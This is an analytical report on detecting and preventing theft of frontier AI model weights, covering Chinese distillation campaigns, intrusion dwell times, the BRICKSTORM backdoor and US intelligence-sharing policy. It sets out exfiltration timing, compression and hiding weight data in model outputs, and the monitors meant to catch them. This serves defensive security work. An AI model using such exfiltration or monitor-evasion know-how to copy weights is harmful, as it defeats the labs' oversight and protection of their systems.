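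Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Most users of such services may have nothing to do with distillation. Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among those who use them to get around the ban. A connection through a reseller is therefore weak evidence by itself, and in the invented example above, a link like this would connect innocent users with attackers.

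Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. (*US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the switch to Moonshot AI, but Anthropic, which saw the traffic, names MiniMax.) The switch suggests that labs should expect such campaigns to target a new model on the day of its release.

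Anthropic did not publish the metadata. It also has an interest in the accusations, because the developers it accused are competitors and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for limiting chip exports. But other organisations have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions in order to harvest its models' answers.

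On 23 April 2026 the White House made the same accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Kratsios described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and prompts designed to make models reveal proprietary information, in a passage quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memo attributed the campaigns to "foreign entities, principally based in China", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The phrase could cover companies, state bodies or both.

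The most detailed official account is a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and list which American models each company used.

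Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and DeepSeek had first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have combined early and later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't undermine the main accusation, which Anthropic had already made on separate grounds, but it is a reason not to rely on individual entries in the lists of models.

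### Whether the Chinese government was involved

The U.S. agencies judge that the distillation campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer this awareness and present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further, describing a practice that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage but do not direct, which would still leave the planning to the companies.

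China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that the United States wants to protect a monopoly. The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

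The ministry has a point that distillation is a legitimate technique, and the American agencies agree. But Xinhua, a state news agency, reports no answer from the ministry to the claims about fraudulent accounts and resellers, which set these campaigns apart from ordinary distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

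Chinese state bodies may still benefit from the results. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that state bodies use distilled models, or that researchers propose using them, for surveillance, military and cyber operations. This adds to the evidence that the state has a standing interest in the capabilities of frontier models, but is little help in predicting how it would try to get them.

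### From distillation to weight theft

The distillation campaigns show that AI companies can detect a large effort to copy their models' abilities while it is under way, and can sometimes identify the people behind it. Anthropic has not reported detecting any of the three developers' plans to distil Claude before the first requests arrived.

Detecting distillation late does much less damage than detecting weight theft late. A distiller needs many answers from the model, so a company that blocks the accounts halfway through may still deny it much of the training data, whereas a thief who has copied the complete weights already has the whole model. Distillation also shows up in the company's usage records, but someone preparing to copy the weights through an engineer's account might never send the model a prompt.

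It is unclear whether distillation makes a later theft more or less likely. A developer that runs thousands of false accounts to distill a model evidently wants its capabilities badly, and may want the weights too. But distillation requires no break-in, and a company that can get most of what it needs this way has less reason to risk stealing the weights. Distillation campaigns could therefore be about as common among developers that don't plan to steal weights as among those that do, which would put the likelihood ratio near 1.

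Distillation can substitute for stealing a model's weights, so blocking it could increase the incentive to steal. An AI company that cuts off a large distillation campaign might sensibly check how well its weights are protected, even with no sign of a plan to steal them. This is only an inference from the incentives, as the public record contains no case in which a blocked distiller turned to stealing weights.

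The same agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning, and not to tell them. Companies can take this precaution on weak evidence, and distillers who don't know they have been identified have less reason to switch to new accounts. However, according to Paganini, legitimate companies with many developers could show some of the warning signs, which include constant use, shared accounts and new accounts that immediately reach their limits. The Next Web points out that each false alarm means an ordinary customer gets worse answers and has no way to know.

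### What private firms cannot see

Each company sees only the part of an operation that touches its own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes AI companies as one part of a larger ecosystem and says that work by peers helped OpenAI's investigations. In the SweetSpecter case, OpenAI learned of an attack on its own staff only through an outside tip. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers spread their distillation across several providers so that none would see the whole campaign. In some cases, Anthropic relied on partners who had seen the same people on their own platforms. Companies can share such information but may be reluctant to give it to competitors.

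Attackers can also keep their prompts from any outside company by running a model with published weights on their own computers. A state group planning to steal Anthropic's weights, for example, could use a downloaded Chinese model instead of Claude. Prompts are therefore most likely to expose attackers who are careless, who think nobody is watching, or who need a stronger model than they can download. A lab that sees no suspicious prompts learns very little about the most careful states, which it has most reason to fear.

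Monitoring prompts also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Customers tell chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and their employers' secrets, and security researchers routinely ask about attacks. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the leading American AI companies monitor misuse with "mixed success" and have to balance preventing it against keeping their products easy to access. Strict identity checks would make false accounts harder to open, but they would deter honest users and require the company to hold more personal data.

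In the invented example, if staff read the conversations of everyone the filter flagged, they would intrude on about 10,000 innocent people to find 45 attackers. If they read only the conversations of flagged users who had also connected from a known attack address, they would intrude on about 10 innocent people. But they would miss any attacker who used a new server, as a well-funded state group preparing its most important theft probably would.

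## Detection after a break-in, and how it compares

A state group that prepares carefully enough to avoid detection by both the agencies and the AI companies still has to break into a lab's systems and copy the files. Once the group is inside, the lab has much less time but better evidence, because the group is working on machines the lab owns and can search.

### How companies find an intruder

Most detection starts with logs, the records that computers keep of logins, opened files and network connections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes collecting the company's logs in one place, where software checks them for suspicious activity. An employee who wants access to the weights must also use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. These requirements mainly prevent theft, but they also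 help detection, because an unapproved attempt is easy to spot if staff open the weights rarely and always with approval. Logs don't help if nobody looks at them, as Google found with Linwei Ding's uploads.

Security staff also look for behaviour that makes no sense for a particular machine. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, give the example of firewalls and similar network devices, which normally contact the internet only to fetch updates or send crash reports to the manufacturer. A connection to anywhere else is very suspicious. The same test would reveal little about an engineer's laptop, which may contact hundreds of websites a day. Like firewalls, servers that run AI models are fairly predictable, because they take in questions and send out answers. But their workload varies so much that an intruder's activity could go unnoticed, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues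 (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

A company can also set out decoys, as Anthropic does. A decoy might be a file named after an unreleased model, stored where no employee has any reason to open it. Apart from the occasional curious employee or badly configured backup program, only an intruder would open it, so any access to the file has a very high likelihood ratio. But an engineer who knows where the real weights are won't open the decoy.

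Often the company finds nothing and learns of the break-in from someone else, such as the police, a security firm or the attackers themselves.

### What the dwell-time figures measure

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, part of Google, investigated for clients in 2025. Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside organisation told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in 14%. The median time from break-in to detection (dwell time) was 14 days overall, but 122 days for espionage.

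The two medians differ partly because criminals often reveal themselves. A ransomware gang locks the victim's files and demands money, which ends its own dwell time. In 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim about the break-in. A spy who has copied a model's weights has good reason to keep quiet. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes criminals as seeking immediate impact and spies as seeking extreme persistence.

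Ransomware only partly explains the low overall median. If attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases, ransomware can't have been more than about a third of the total. The rest of the short cases must be other break-ins that victims discovered quickly. Financially motivated groups made up 41% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, and espionage groups made up 16%.

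A median also does not show how long the longest cases last. Suppose victims discover 84 of 100 intrusions within a month, and the other 16 are espionage cases that last four months each. The median would be the same if those 16 lasted four years. An AI lab that used the 14-day figure to plan for a state intruder would be relying mostly on data about ordinary thieves.

Even 122 days probably understates how long the most skilful spies go undetected, because the figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found. A lab also shouldn't count on finding a state intruder itself. Outside organisations gave the first notice in only 15% of ransomware cases, so their share of the other cases must have been higher than the overall 34%.

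### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a system unnoticed. The security company NVISO traced its use against European industries back to at least 2022. In September 2025 Yoder and colleagues reported that hacking groups with suspected links to China had used it against American law firms, software providers and technology companies, and had gone undetected for 393 days on average. A few very long cases can raise an average, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 122-day median for espionage. It does show that a capable group can stay inside well-resourced companies for more than a year.

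The intruders put BRICKSTORM on network devices and on servers that manage virtual machines (computers simulated in software). These systems can't run the usual security programs, and many companies don't have a complete list of them. In at least two cases, the intruders copied a virtual machine that held passwords or login data and read the files from the copy without switching it on, so the security software inside it never ran.

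Some of the thefts were close to what an AI lab might face, although Yoder and colleagues do not mention model weights. In several cases the intruders logged in to a company's internal code repository with valid passwords and downloaded the code. They also read the email of developers and system administrators. An intruder using an engineer's password looks much like the engineer, so a lab would have to notice an unusual time, location or amount of data.

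Investigators often couldn't establish how the intruders got in, because the logs from that time no longer existed. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, less than a quarter of the average BRICKSTORM dwell time. An AI lab in this position might learn that a foreign group had been in its network for a year and still not know whether the group had taken the weights. According to Mandiant, victims who can't establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst.

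Sharing the addresses of known control servers helps against careless groups but would have done little here, because the investigators never saw the intruders use the same control address or the same copy of the malware against two victims. Searching devices and old backups for recurring patterns in BRICKSTORM's code worked better. In several cases the intruders had already deleted the malware, and only the backups showed that it had been there. A company can also discover an intruder and still fail to remove it. One victim had already begun its investigation when the intruders installed a new copy, set to stay silent for months.

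### How long the copying takes

Dwell times of weeks or months matter because copying a model can take only hours. Copying two terabytes of weights takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. The overall median dwell time of 14 days is about 75 times as long as the faster copy takes.

Brown and colleagues model the thief's chance of finishing as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of discovery and T is the number of days the copying takes. If half of all spies go undiscovered for at least 122 days, and the daily chance of discovery is constant, p is about 0.57%. The last column of the table uses that figure.

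| Speed of copying | Data per day | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 99.9% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.08 terabytes | 44 hours | 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 gigabytes | 18.5 days | 90% |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | 185 days | 35% |
| 100 kilobits per second | 1.08 gigabytes | about 5 years | less than 0.01% |

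Slowing a thief from hours to weeks helps little if the defender usually needs months to notice a break-in. It helps much more when the copying takes longer than a typical dwell time. Better detection has a similar effect. If the chance of discovery were 5% a day, a thief copying at 10 megabits per second would finish undiscovered only about 39% of the time.

These percentages are rough. The 122-day median comes from all kinds of companies, and a lab may watch its weights far more closely than most companies watch their data. The formula also ignores the chance that sending out terabytes would attract attention. But Brown and colleagues show that a thief could finish much sooner by compressing the weights first. Models also differ in size, and a 10-terabyte model would take five times as long to copy.

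Dwell time also starts well before the copying, because the intruder may need weeks to find the weights and gain access to them. A lab that discovers the intruder during those weeks loses no weights, however quickly its network could have transferred them.

### Limits on outgoing data

A lab can choose which row of the table applies by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was an early advocate of this. Its *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024) gave a chance of about 60% that upload limits, combined with compressed model outputs, would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees. A few months later, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposed that a second AI model check whether outgoing text looks like normal language. If the lab let out only 1 gigabyte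 a day unchecked, 2 terabytes would take 2,000 days to leave.

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for what customers need. The blog post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a cap just high enough for customers would delay a thief by about one day. A reader objected that a thief who used the entire allowance would leave nothing for customers, and somebody would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. The author agreed, so one day is the worst case. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to use a small part of the traffic and take longer.

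The lab can tighten the cap if it compresses legitimate traffic. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a language model to predict the text of chatbot answers, so the sender had to transmit only what the model failed to predict. This shrank the answers to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so the lab gains more from compression than the thief does.

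The same researchers tried a much stricter arrangement, with mixed results. In it, a powerful model sends out only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model's questions. On a set of school maths problems that only the stronger models could solve, the weaker model corrected 23% of its mistakes after ten answers. But it corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from reconsidering the problems. The researchers acknowledge in their blog post that this method isn't ready for real use.

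A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in the answers that customers receive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate server that repeats the model's calculations and flags words the model would have been very unlikely to choose. The paper estimates that hidden data could then make up less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. By then a newer model might have made the stolen one much less valuable. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, which for a million checks would mean as many as 10,000 false alarms or about 100. The check covers only the model's answers, so it would miss weights stolen by another route.

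*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for the highest of RAND's security levels. A lab would keep the weights on an isolated network and use hardware to limit how much data leaves it, which should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". This assumes that the weights are much larger than anything the lab needs to send out. The draft says that a lab for which this isn't true will need other controls.

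A cap also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. The draft requires labs to use encrypted storage devices for any transfer above the limit, so somebody has to handle those devices. A cap does little to protect research ideas either, since they can be short enough to fit easily within a limit of even 1 gigabyte a day.

By May 2025, Anthropic had introduced what it called preliminary limits. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed. It also found that setting the limits required it to learn where its data was going, which helped its security staff detect other problems.

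### What a lab can still do after the theft

A lab that discovers the theft after the copying has finished can't recover the weights the way police might recover a stolen prototype. The thief can make more copies within hours, and a government that seized one copy could not show that there were no others. The lab also can't switch off a model that runs on the thief's own computers, which a state can keep offline and beyond the reach of any foreign court.

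Discovering a theft late is still useful. The lab can close the route the thief used before its next model, which will probably be more valuable, is ready. Investigators can study the intruder's tools so that other labs know what to look for. They may also identify the group, which gives the government a basis for sanctions or a diplomatic protest. Prosecutors can charge anyone within their reach, and Google's logs, for example, helped convict Ding. Knowing about the theft also helps a government judge what the state that obtained the weights can now do.

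A watermark might let the developer prove that a model is a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tested one made of tiny changes to the weights, which are meant to leave the model's behaviour intact. It encoded 128 bits that could record when and where the developer had stored each copy. If each data centre held a differently marked copy, the watermark would show which one the thief had robbed. Adding it took a tenth of a second. The researchers could still read all 128 bits after training the model further, as a thief might do to adapt it.

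However, they marked only one layer, used a small amount of further training, and did not test whether someone who knew about the watermark could remove it. The developer also needs the suspect weights to read it. If a state published the model or lost control of a copy, the watermark could be strong evidence. If the state used the model only inside its intelligence service, the developer would have nothing to examine. If it sold access to the model, the developer could compare the answers with its own model's, but similar answers might also result from distillation.

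### Early and late detection compared

Detection inside the lab's systems is most valuable before the copying ends, so the table treats that period separately.

| | Before entry | After entry, before the copying ends | After the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gained | Possibly months, but hard to predict | Hours to months, depending on the intruder's progress and the limits on outgoing data | None for these weights; some for the next model |
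| Specificity | Often a state or a group; seldom a named lab, file or date | The lab, the account and the machines; often not who is behind them | Potentially the files, the route and the group, if the logs still exist |
| False alarms | Very many, because real plans are rare | Many for odd logins, few for decoys | Fewest, because investigators can check the evidence |
| Outsiders | Good only if they need new tools, servers or recruits | Good on systems the lab monitors, poor on network devices | Good if logs or backups survive |
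| Insiders | Poor, unless someone recruits them or they talk | Good for unapproved access, poor for access that is part of the job | Good if the logs name the person |
| Who holds the evidence | Intelligence agencies, security firms, other companies | The lab and its cloud provider | The lab, investigators and perhaps whoever finds the copy |
| Action it permits | Precautions, closer watching, sometimes a trap | Cutting connections, locking accounts, moving the weights | Repairs, prosecution, sanctions, warning others |

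The difference in false alarms comes largely from how easily the observer can check a suspicion. An agency that suspects a plan may never find out whether it was right, but a lab that sees an odd login can ask the employee about it the same day.

A warning before a break-in can let a lab prevent more harm than detection afterward. A lab that finds an intruder after three weeks may have stopped the theft of the weights, but the intruder could have spent those weeks reading email and research notes.

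### Where an extra dollar should go

The case for spending money on security is that good security works against any thief. A cap on outgoing data slows Chinese, Russian and criminal intruders equally, including those no agency has heard of, and it works whether or not anyone has predicted the date of the attack. Stronger defences also reduce the harm that a warning could prevent.

The value of a warning depends on the lab's security, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 of every 100 state attempts to steal a lab's weights would succeed. A programme to detect plans finds one in ten, and a warning halves the chance that the attempt succeeds, so the programme prevents 3 thefts per 100 attempts. If the same money spent on security would cut successes from 60 to 50, it would prevent 10 thefts, making security the better purchase. Once the lab has cut successes to 10 in 100, the warning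 programme prevents only half a theft per 100 attempts.

But security also becomes more expensive as it improves, because the cheap measures come first. At some point the same money might reduce the successes only from 10 to 9.8. The warning programme would then be the better purchase again, even though it is worth less than before. The decision therefore depends on how much cheap security remains.

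The published evidence suggests that, at least until recently, labs could still add many defenses. The standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 explicitly did not cover state hackers who specifically target the company, or insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state. Thiergart and colleagues aim for their highest level of protection to be possible by 2028 or 2029, because the buildings and chips it needs take years to plan. Labs can already store logs for longer and keep a complete list of network devices, which would have helped many of the BRICKSTORM victims.

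The same timetable supports the case for warning. If the strongest protection is still two years or so away, labs have to manage without it until then. They can't run every emergency measure all the time, because isolating the weights slows down research and service to customers. A warning can help a lab decide when the slowdown is worthwhile. Some of the protection also depends on outside information about people. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough against the most capable states, or whether labs will need help from governments. If a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer with legitimate access to the weights, its own messages may be easier to detect than any change in the engineer's behaviour at work.

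Experts who compared these options did not put either one clearly ahead. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from AI companies, government and research ranked possible improvements to AI security. They ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. This is only mild support for early warning, because the shared information would include reports of past attacks. Plans for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness. Two kinds of hardware protection for weights were in the top ten for importance, but neither was among the six most cost-effective measures. Some of the authors work for a company that sells security tests to AI labs, and specifications for such tests came second for cost-effectiveness. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check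 the paper for bias.

The choice also depends on who is paying. An AI company can't lawfully buy intercepted messages, and it couldn't build a network of human sources for a few million dollars. It can limit its outgoing data, keep its logs for two years and put decoys next to its weights, so it should spend on those measures first. An intelligence agency can't set those data limits for the company, but it already listens to many of the groups that might attempt the theft, so adding model weights to the subjects its analysts look for could cost little.

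## Acting on a warning: secrecy, legal limits and mistaken suspicion

An intelligence agency that learns of a plan to steal model weights usually can't stop the theft alone, because the weights are on a company's servers. Someone has to give the company enough detail to respond. But the agency will want to hide how it found out, and the law restricts what it may collect and share. If the warning concerns a person rather than a server, acting on it can also ruin someone innocent.

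### From an intercept to a lab

In an invented example, the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer orders a subordinate to get a particular storage engineer's password at one AI lab by June. The NSA's report on the message is classified, so only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, and the background check can take months. An agency can sometimes clear an executive for a single briefing, but the executive can't repeat the secret to the engineers who would have to act on it, many of whom may be foreign nationals.

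The agency can also write a version that leaves out the source. Analysts often divide a report with a "tear line" and put the text they can share more widely below it. The less detail the lab receives, the less it can do with the warning.

| Version | Who could hear it | What it would contain | What the lab could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Cleared staff with a need to know | The order, the engineer, the deadline | Protect that engineer's account, perhaps set a trap |
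| Specific summary | The lab's security team | A state wants the passwords of the lab's storage engineers | Replace those passwords with physical keys, check recent logins |
| General notice | Every AI developer | States are targeting people with access to weights | Remind staff, review who has access |

In December 2026, the NSA said publicly that foreign spies were targeting the labs' models and people. That statement was even less specific than the general notice.

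A more detailed warning also puts the source in more danger. If only four people heard the order and the lab changes one engineer's password the next morning, the foreign service will suspect that one of the four leaked it or that their phones were compromised. The lab could hide its reason by changing the whole department's passwords in a routine update. The agency could hide which lab is the target by warning several. If the agency sees a 50% chance of a plan against one lab and sends the same notice to ten, each lab can infer only about a 5% chance that it is the target. Under the cost-loss rule, that can still justify a cheap precaution. If an ally supplied the intelligence, the agency will normally also need the ally's consent to share it.

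Since 2015, US agencies have had a formal duty to warn people of threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but the duty doesn't cover theft. Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in 2013, is more relevant to theft. It told agencies to write unclassified reports about cyber threats to specific American organisations and get them to the targets quickly, while protecting sources. An agency can therefore still withhold a warning to protect a source.

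A warning that an engineer has already agreed to help a foreign intelligence service is the hardest kind to act on. The lab could protect the weights without singling anyone out by requiring everyone who opens them to get a second person's approval. If it dismisses the engineer, it may be unable to explain why, and the engineer can't answer evidence they haven't seen.

### The FBI's calls to the Democratic National Committee

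A warning can also reach the right organisation and still achieve nothing. In September 2015 an FBI agent, Adrian Hawkins, phoned the US Democratic National Committee. According to a December 2016 reconstruction in The New York Times, the switchboard put him through to the help desk, where he told a technical-support contractor that hackers called "the Dukes", also known as Cozy Bear, had compromised at least one of the committee's computers.

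The contractor looked up the Dukes online, made a quick check of the logs and found nothing. He wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI. Hawkins left more messages in October, which the contractor didn't return because he had nothing to report. In November Hawkins called again to say that one of the committee's computers was sending information to Russia. The committee did not install the monitoring tools that revealed the intruders until April 2016, about seven months after the first call.

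The call came too late to keep Cozy Bear out. In April 2016 a second group, part of Russian military intelligence, also broke in and took emails that WikiLeaks later published. Nobody had warned the committee about this group, but the committee might have stopped it by searching its network properly and improving its defences the previous autumn.

The FBI had accurate information and got it to the committee, but it did not reach anyone who could authorize spending or shut down a network. For months it relied on phone calls, although its office was within walking distance. An AI lab can reduce this risk with little effort by giving the FBI the name of a senior contact and agreeing in advance on how to check that a caller is genuine. AI labs are probably better prepared than the committee was. OpenAI, for example, acted on the outside tip about SweetSpecter in 2024.

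### US policy in December 2026

President Trump signed the current policy, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". These may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, running joint tests and improving data-centre security. Nothing obliges a company to join or an agency to share a particular warning.

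NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, the Biden administration's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. NSM-25 was more explicit about spying, stating that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI research.

| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence priorities | A review to improve the detection of foreign intelligence threats to US AI | Priority for collection on foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness |
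| Weak points | A list of critical points in the AI supply chain and the likeliest ways to attack them | No such list; baseline security practices for the government's own AI |
| Help for companies | Assistance "as necessary" | Voluntary partnerships, with threat intelligence and vetting among the options |
| Secret part | A classified annex | A classified annex, due within 90 days |

The biggest loss for early warning is NSM-25's order to make sure that the intelligence agencies' priorities covered foreign spying on American AI. NSPM-11 instead gives priority to foreign AI itself. Collection on foreign AI may show that a state's developers have fallen behind and want help, which is evidence of a standing interest. But an analyst assessing how good a Chinese model is may never read the messages of the unit planning to steal an American one.

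The loss may be smaller in practice than on paper. The 90-day deadline for the NSM-25 review fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office, and no results have been published. The agencies may have changed their priorities then and kept the changes, or the classified annex to NSPM-11 may contain a similar order. NSPM-11 is also more useful to a lab in one respect, because it lists the kinds of help an agency may offer.

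U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of its supply chain that would help an adversary most. The NSA may issue it in classified or unclassified form, and the section sets no deadline. Such guidance can improve a lab's defences, but it does not warn the lab of a particular plan to steal from it.

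The NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, is largely responsible for working with companies. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would have the centre run a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence with AI companies. The NSA would have to write procedures for removing sources from reports, and the suggested methods include tear lines and cleared company staff. It could brief one company or several at once, but could not use the programme to favour a competitor.

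The pilot's rules could hinder a response. A company would need the NSA's permission to share the intelligence with anyone outside the agencies and the eligible companies. To be eligible, a company must provide AI services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A lab might therefore need permission to warn a data-centre operator with no defence contracts that a thief was interested in its building. The definition also requires an eligible "person" to be a US citizen, which makes sense for an individual but is an odd test for a company.

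The pilot was still a proposal on 8 December 2026. The U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated that day, includes a division for the year's intelligence act, but Congress had not yet passed it.

### Proposals for a stronger channel

Several former officials consider these arrangements too weak. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser from 2017 to 2018, said that counterintelligence "has lagged way behind". He blamed the shift of resources from tracking Chinese spies to counterterrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that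 the White House has issued counterintelligence orders for quantum computing but has no equivalent framework for AI.

None of this testimony shows that agencies missed a particular plot. Former officials may also know little about what the agencies have done since they left office. The comparison with quantum computing is better evidence, because anyone can check in the published orders that only one of the two technologies has a counterintelligence plan.

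In testimony to the same committee, Feith proposes that the government identify the point at which a company's technology becomes important enough for foreign spies to want it, which he calls a "counterintelligence threshold". Such a company would get threat intelligence, voluntary security assessments and a named contact of the kind that would have helped the Democratic National Committee. Stricter duties would apply only if it received classified information or sensitive contracts. For frontier labs, Feith wants a lasting agreement in which agencies supply classified intelligence and help with vetting, and the labs meet serious security standards in return.

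Companies could also warn one another through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Banks, power companies and other industries already have ISACs, where members pool reports of attacks. If one AI lab found a fake login page, it could send the details to the others before the attackers used the same server against them. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* called for an AI-ISAC and classified briefings for developers. The White House then included an AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

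The labs already have a smaller arrangement. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such bodies are best at passing on technical details that a member has already seen, and they do not intercept communications themselves.

Britain divides the work between two agencies. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises companies on foreign spies and insiders. The National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service called Early Warning, which alerts organisations to signs of malicious activity on their networks. The service mostly reports machines already compromised or vulnerable, so it would rarely reveal a plan to steal model weights.

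### The case against closer ties

An agency that warns a lab about spies can also put pressure on the lab. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies told the NSA and a government testing centre about fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. According to VandeHei, the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime".

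*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA denied slowing technology down. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says the agency did not disclose whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. VandeHei approves of the NSA's involvement, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". A pause may well have been sensible in this case. The objection is that the public can't judge such requests if they stay secret, and that a lab that relies on the NSA for warnings will find it harder to refuse them.

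Contracts give the government more leverage. NSPM-11 directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The White House lists threat intelligence sharing among the possible exceptions, but each can last at most a year. Under the Senate's pilot, a lab that lost all its defence and intelligence contracts would no longer be eligible for warnings, although foreign spies would want its weights as much as before.

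The NSA's interest in keeping some software flaws secret for its own spying also conflicts with protecting AI labs. The U.S. Senate bill would require the NSA to check whether the government's existing process for deciding which flaws to disclose can handle flaws in AI systems, including those that allow model theft.

Customers outside the United States send AI models confidential material, and they could reasonably fear that a lab working closely with the NSA would pass some of it on. Sharing secrets with the government also gives thieves another place to steal them from. In November 2026, Nextgov reported that someone had hacked an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

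These objections are much stronger against a broad partnership than against a narrow channel for warnings. An agency can tell a lab that a foreign unit is studying its engineers without inspecting unreleased models or receiving customers' prompts. The Senate bill partly separates the two by barring the pilot from setting standards for AI development. The Cipher Brief article, by contrast, calls for officials to learn about models that companies never intend to release. That may be desirable for other reasons, but a lab can receive a warning without agreeing to it.

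### What the law lets agencies collect and share

US surveillance law depends heavily on who the target is and where they are. "US persons" include citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States, so an American AI lab is a US person. Analysts who find the lab's name in an intercept normally replace it with a phrase such as "a US company" before circulating the report. They may restore the name only on request, when a reader needs it to understand the intelligence, as would usually be the case with a planned theft.

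| Authority | What it allows | Main limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Collecting foreigners' messages with the help of US companies | Targets must be non-US persons outside the United States | Lapsed in June; collection continues until March 2027 |
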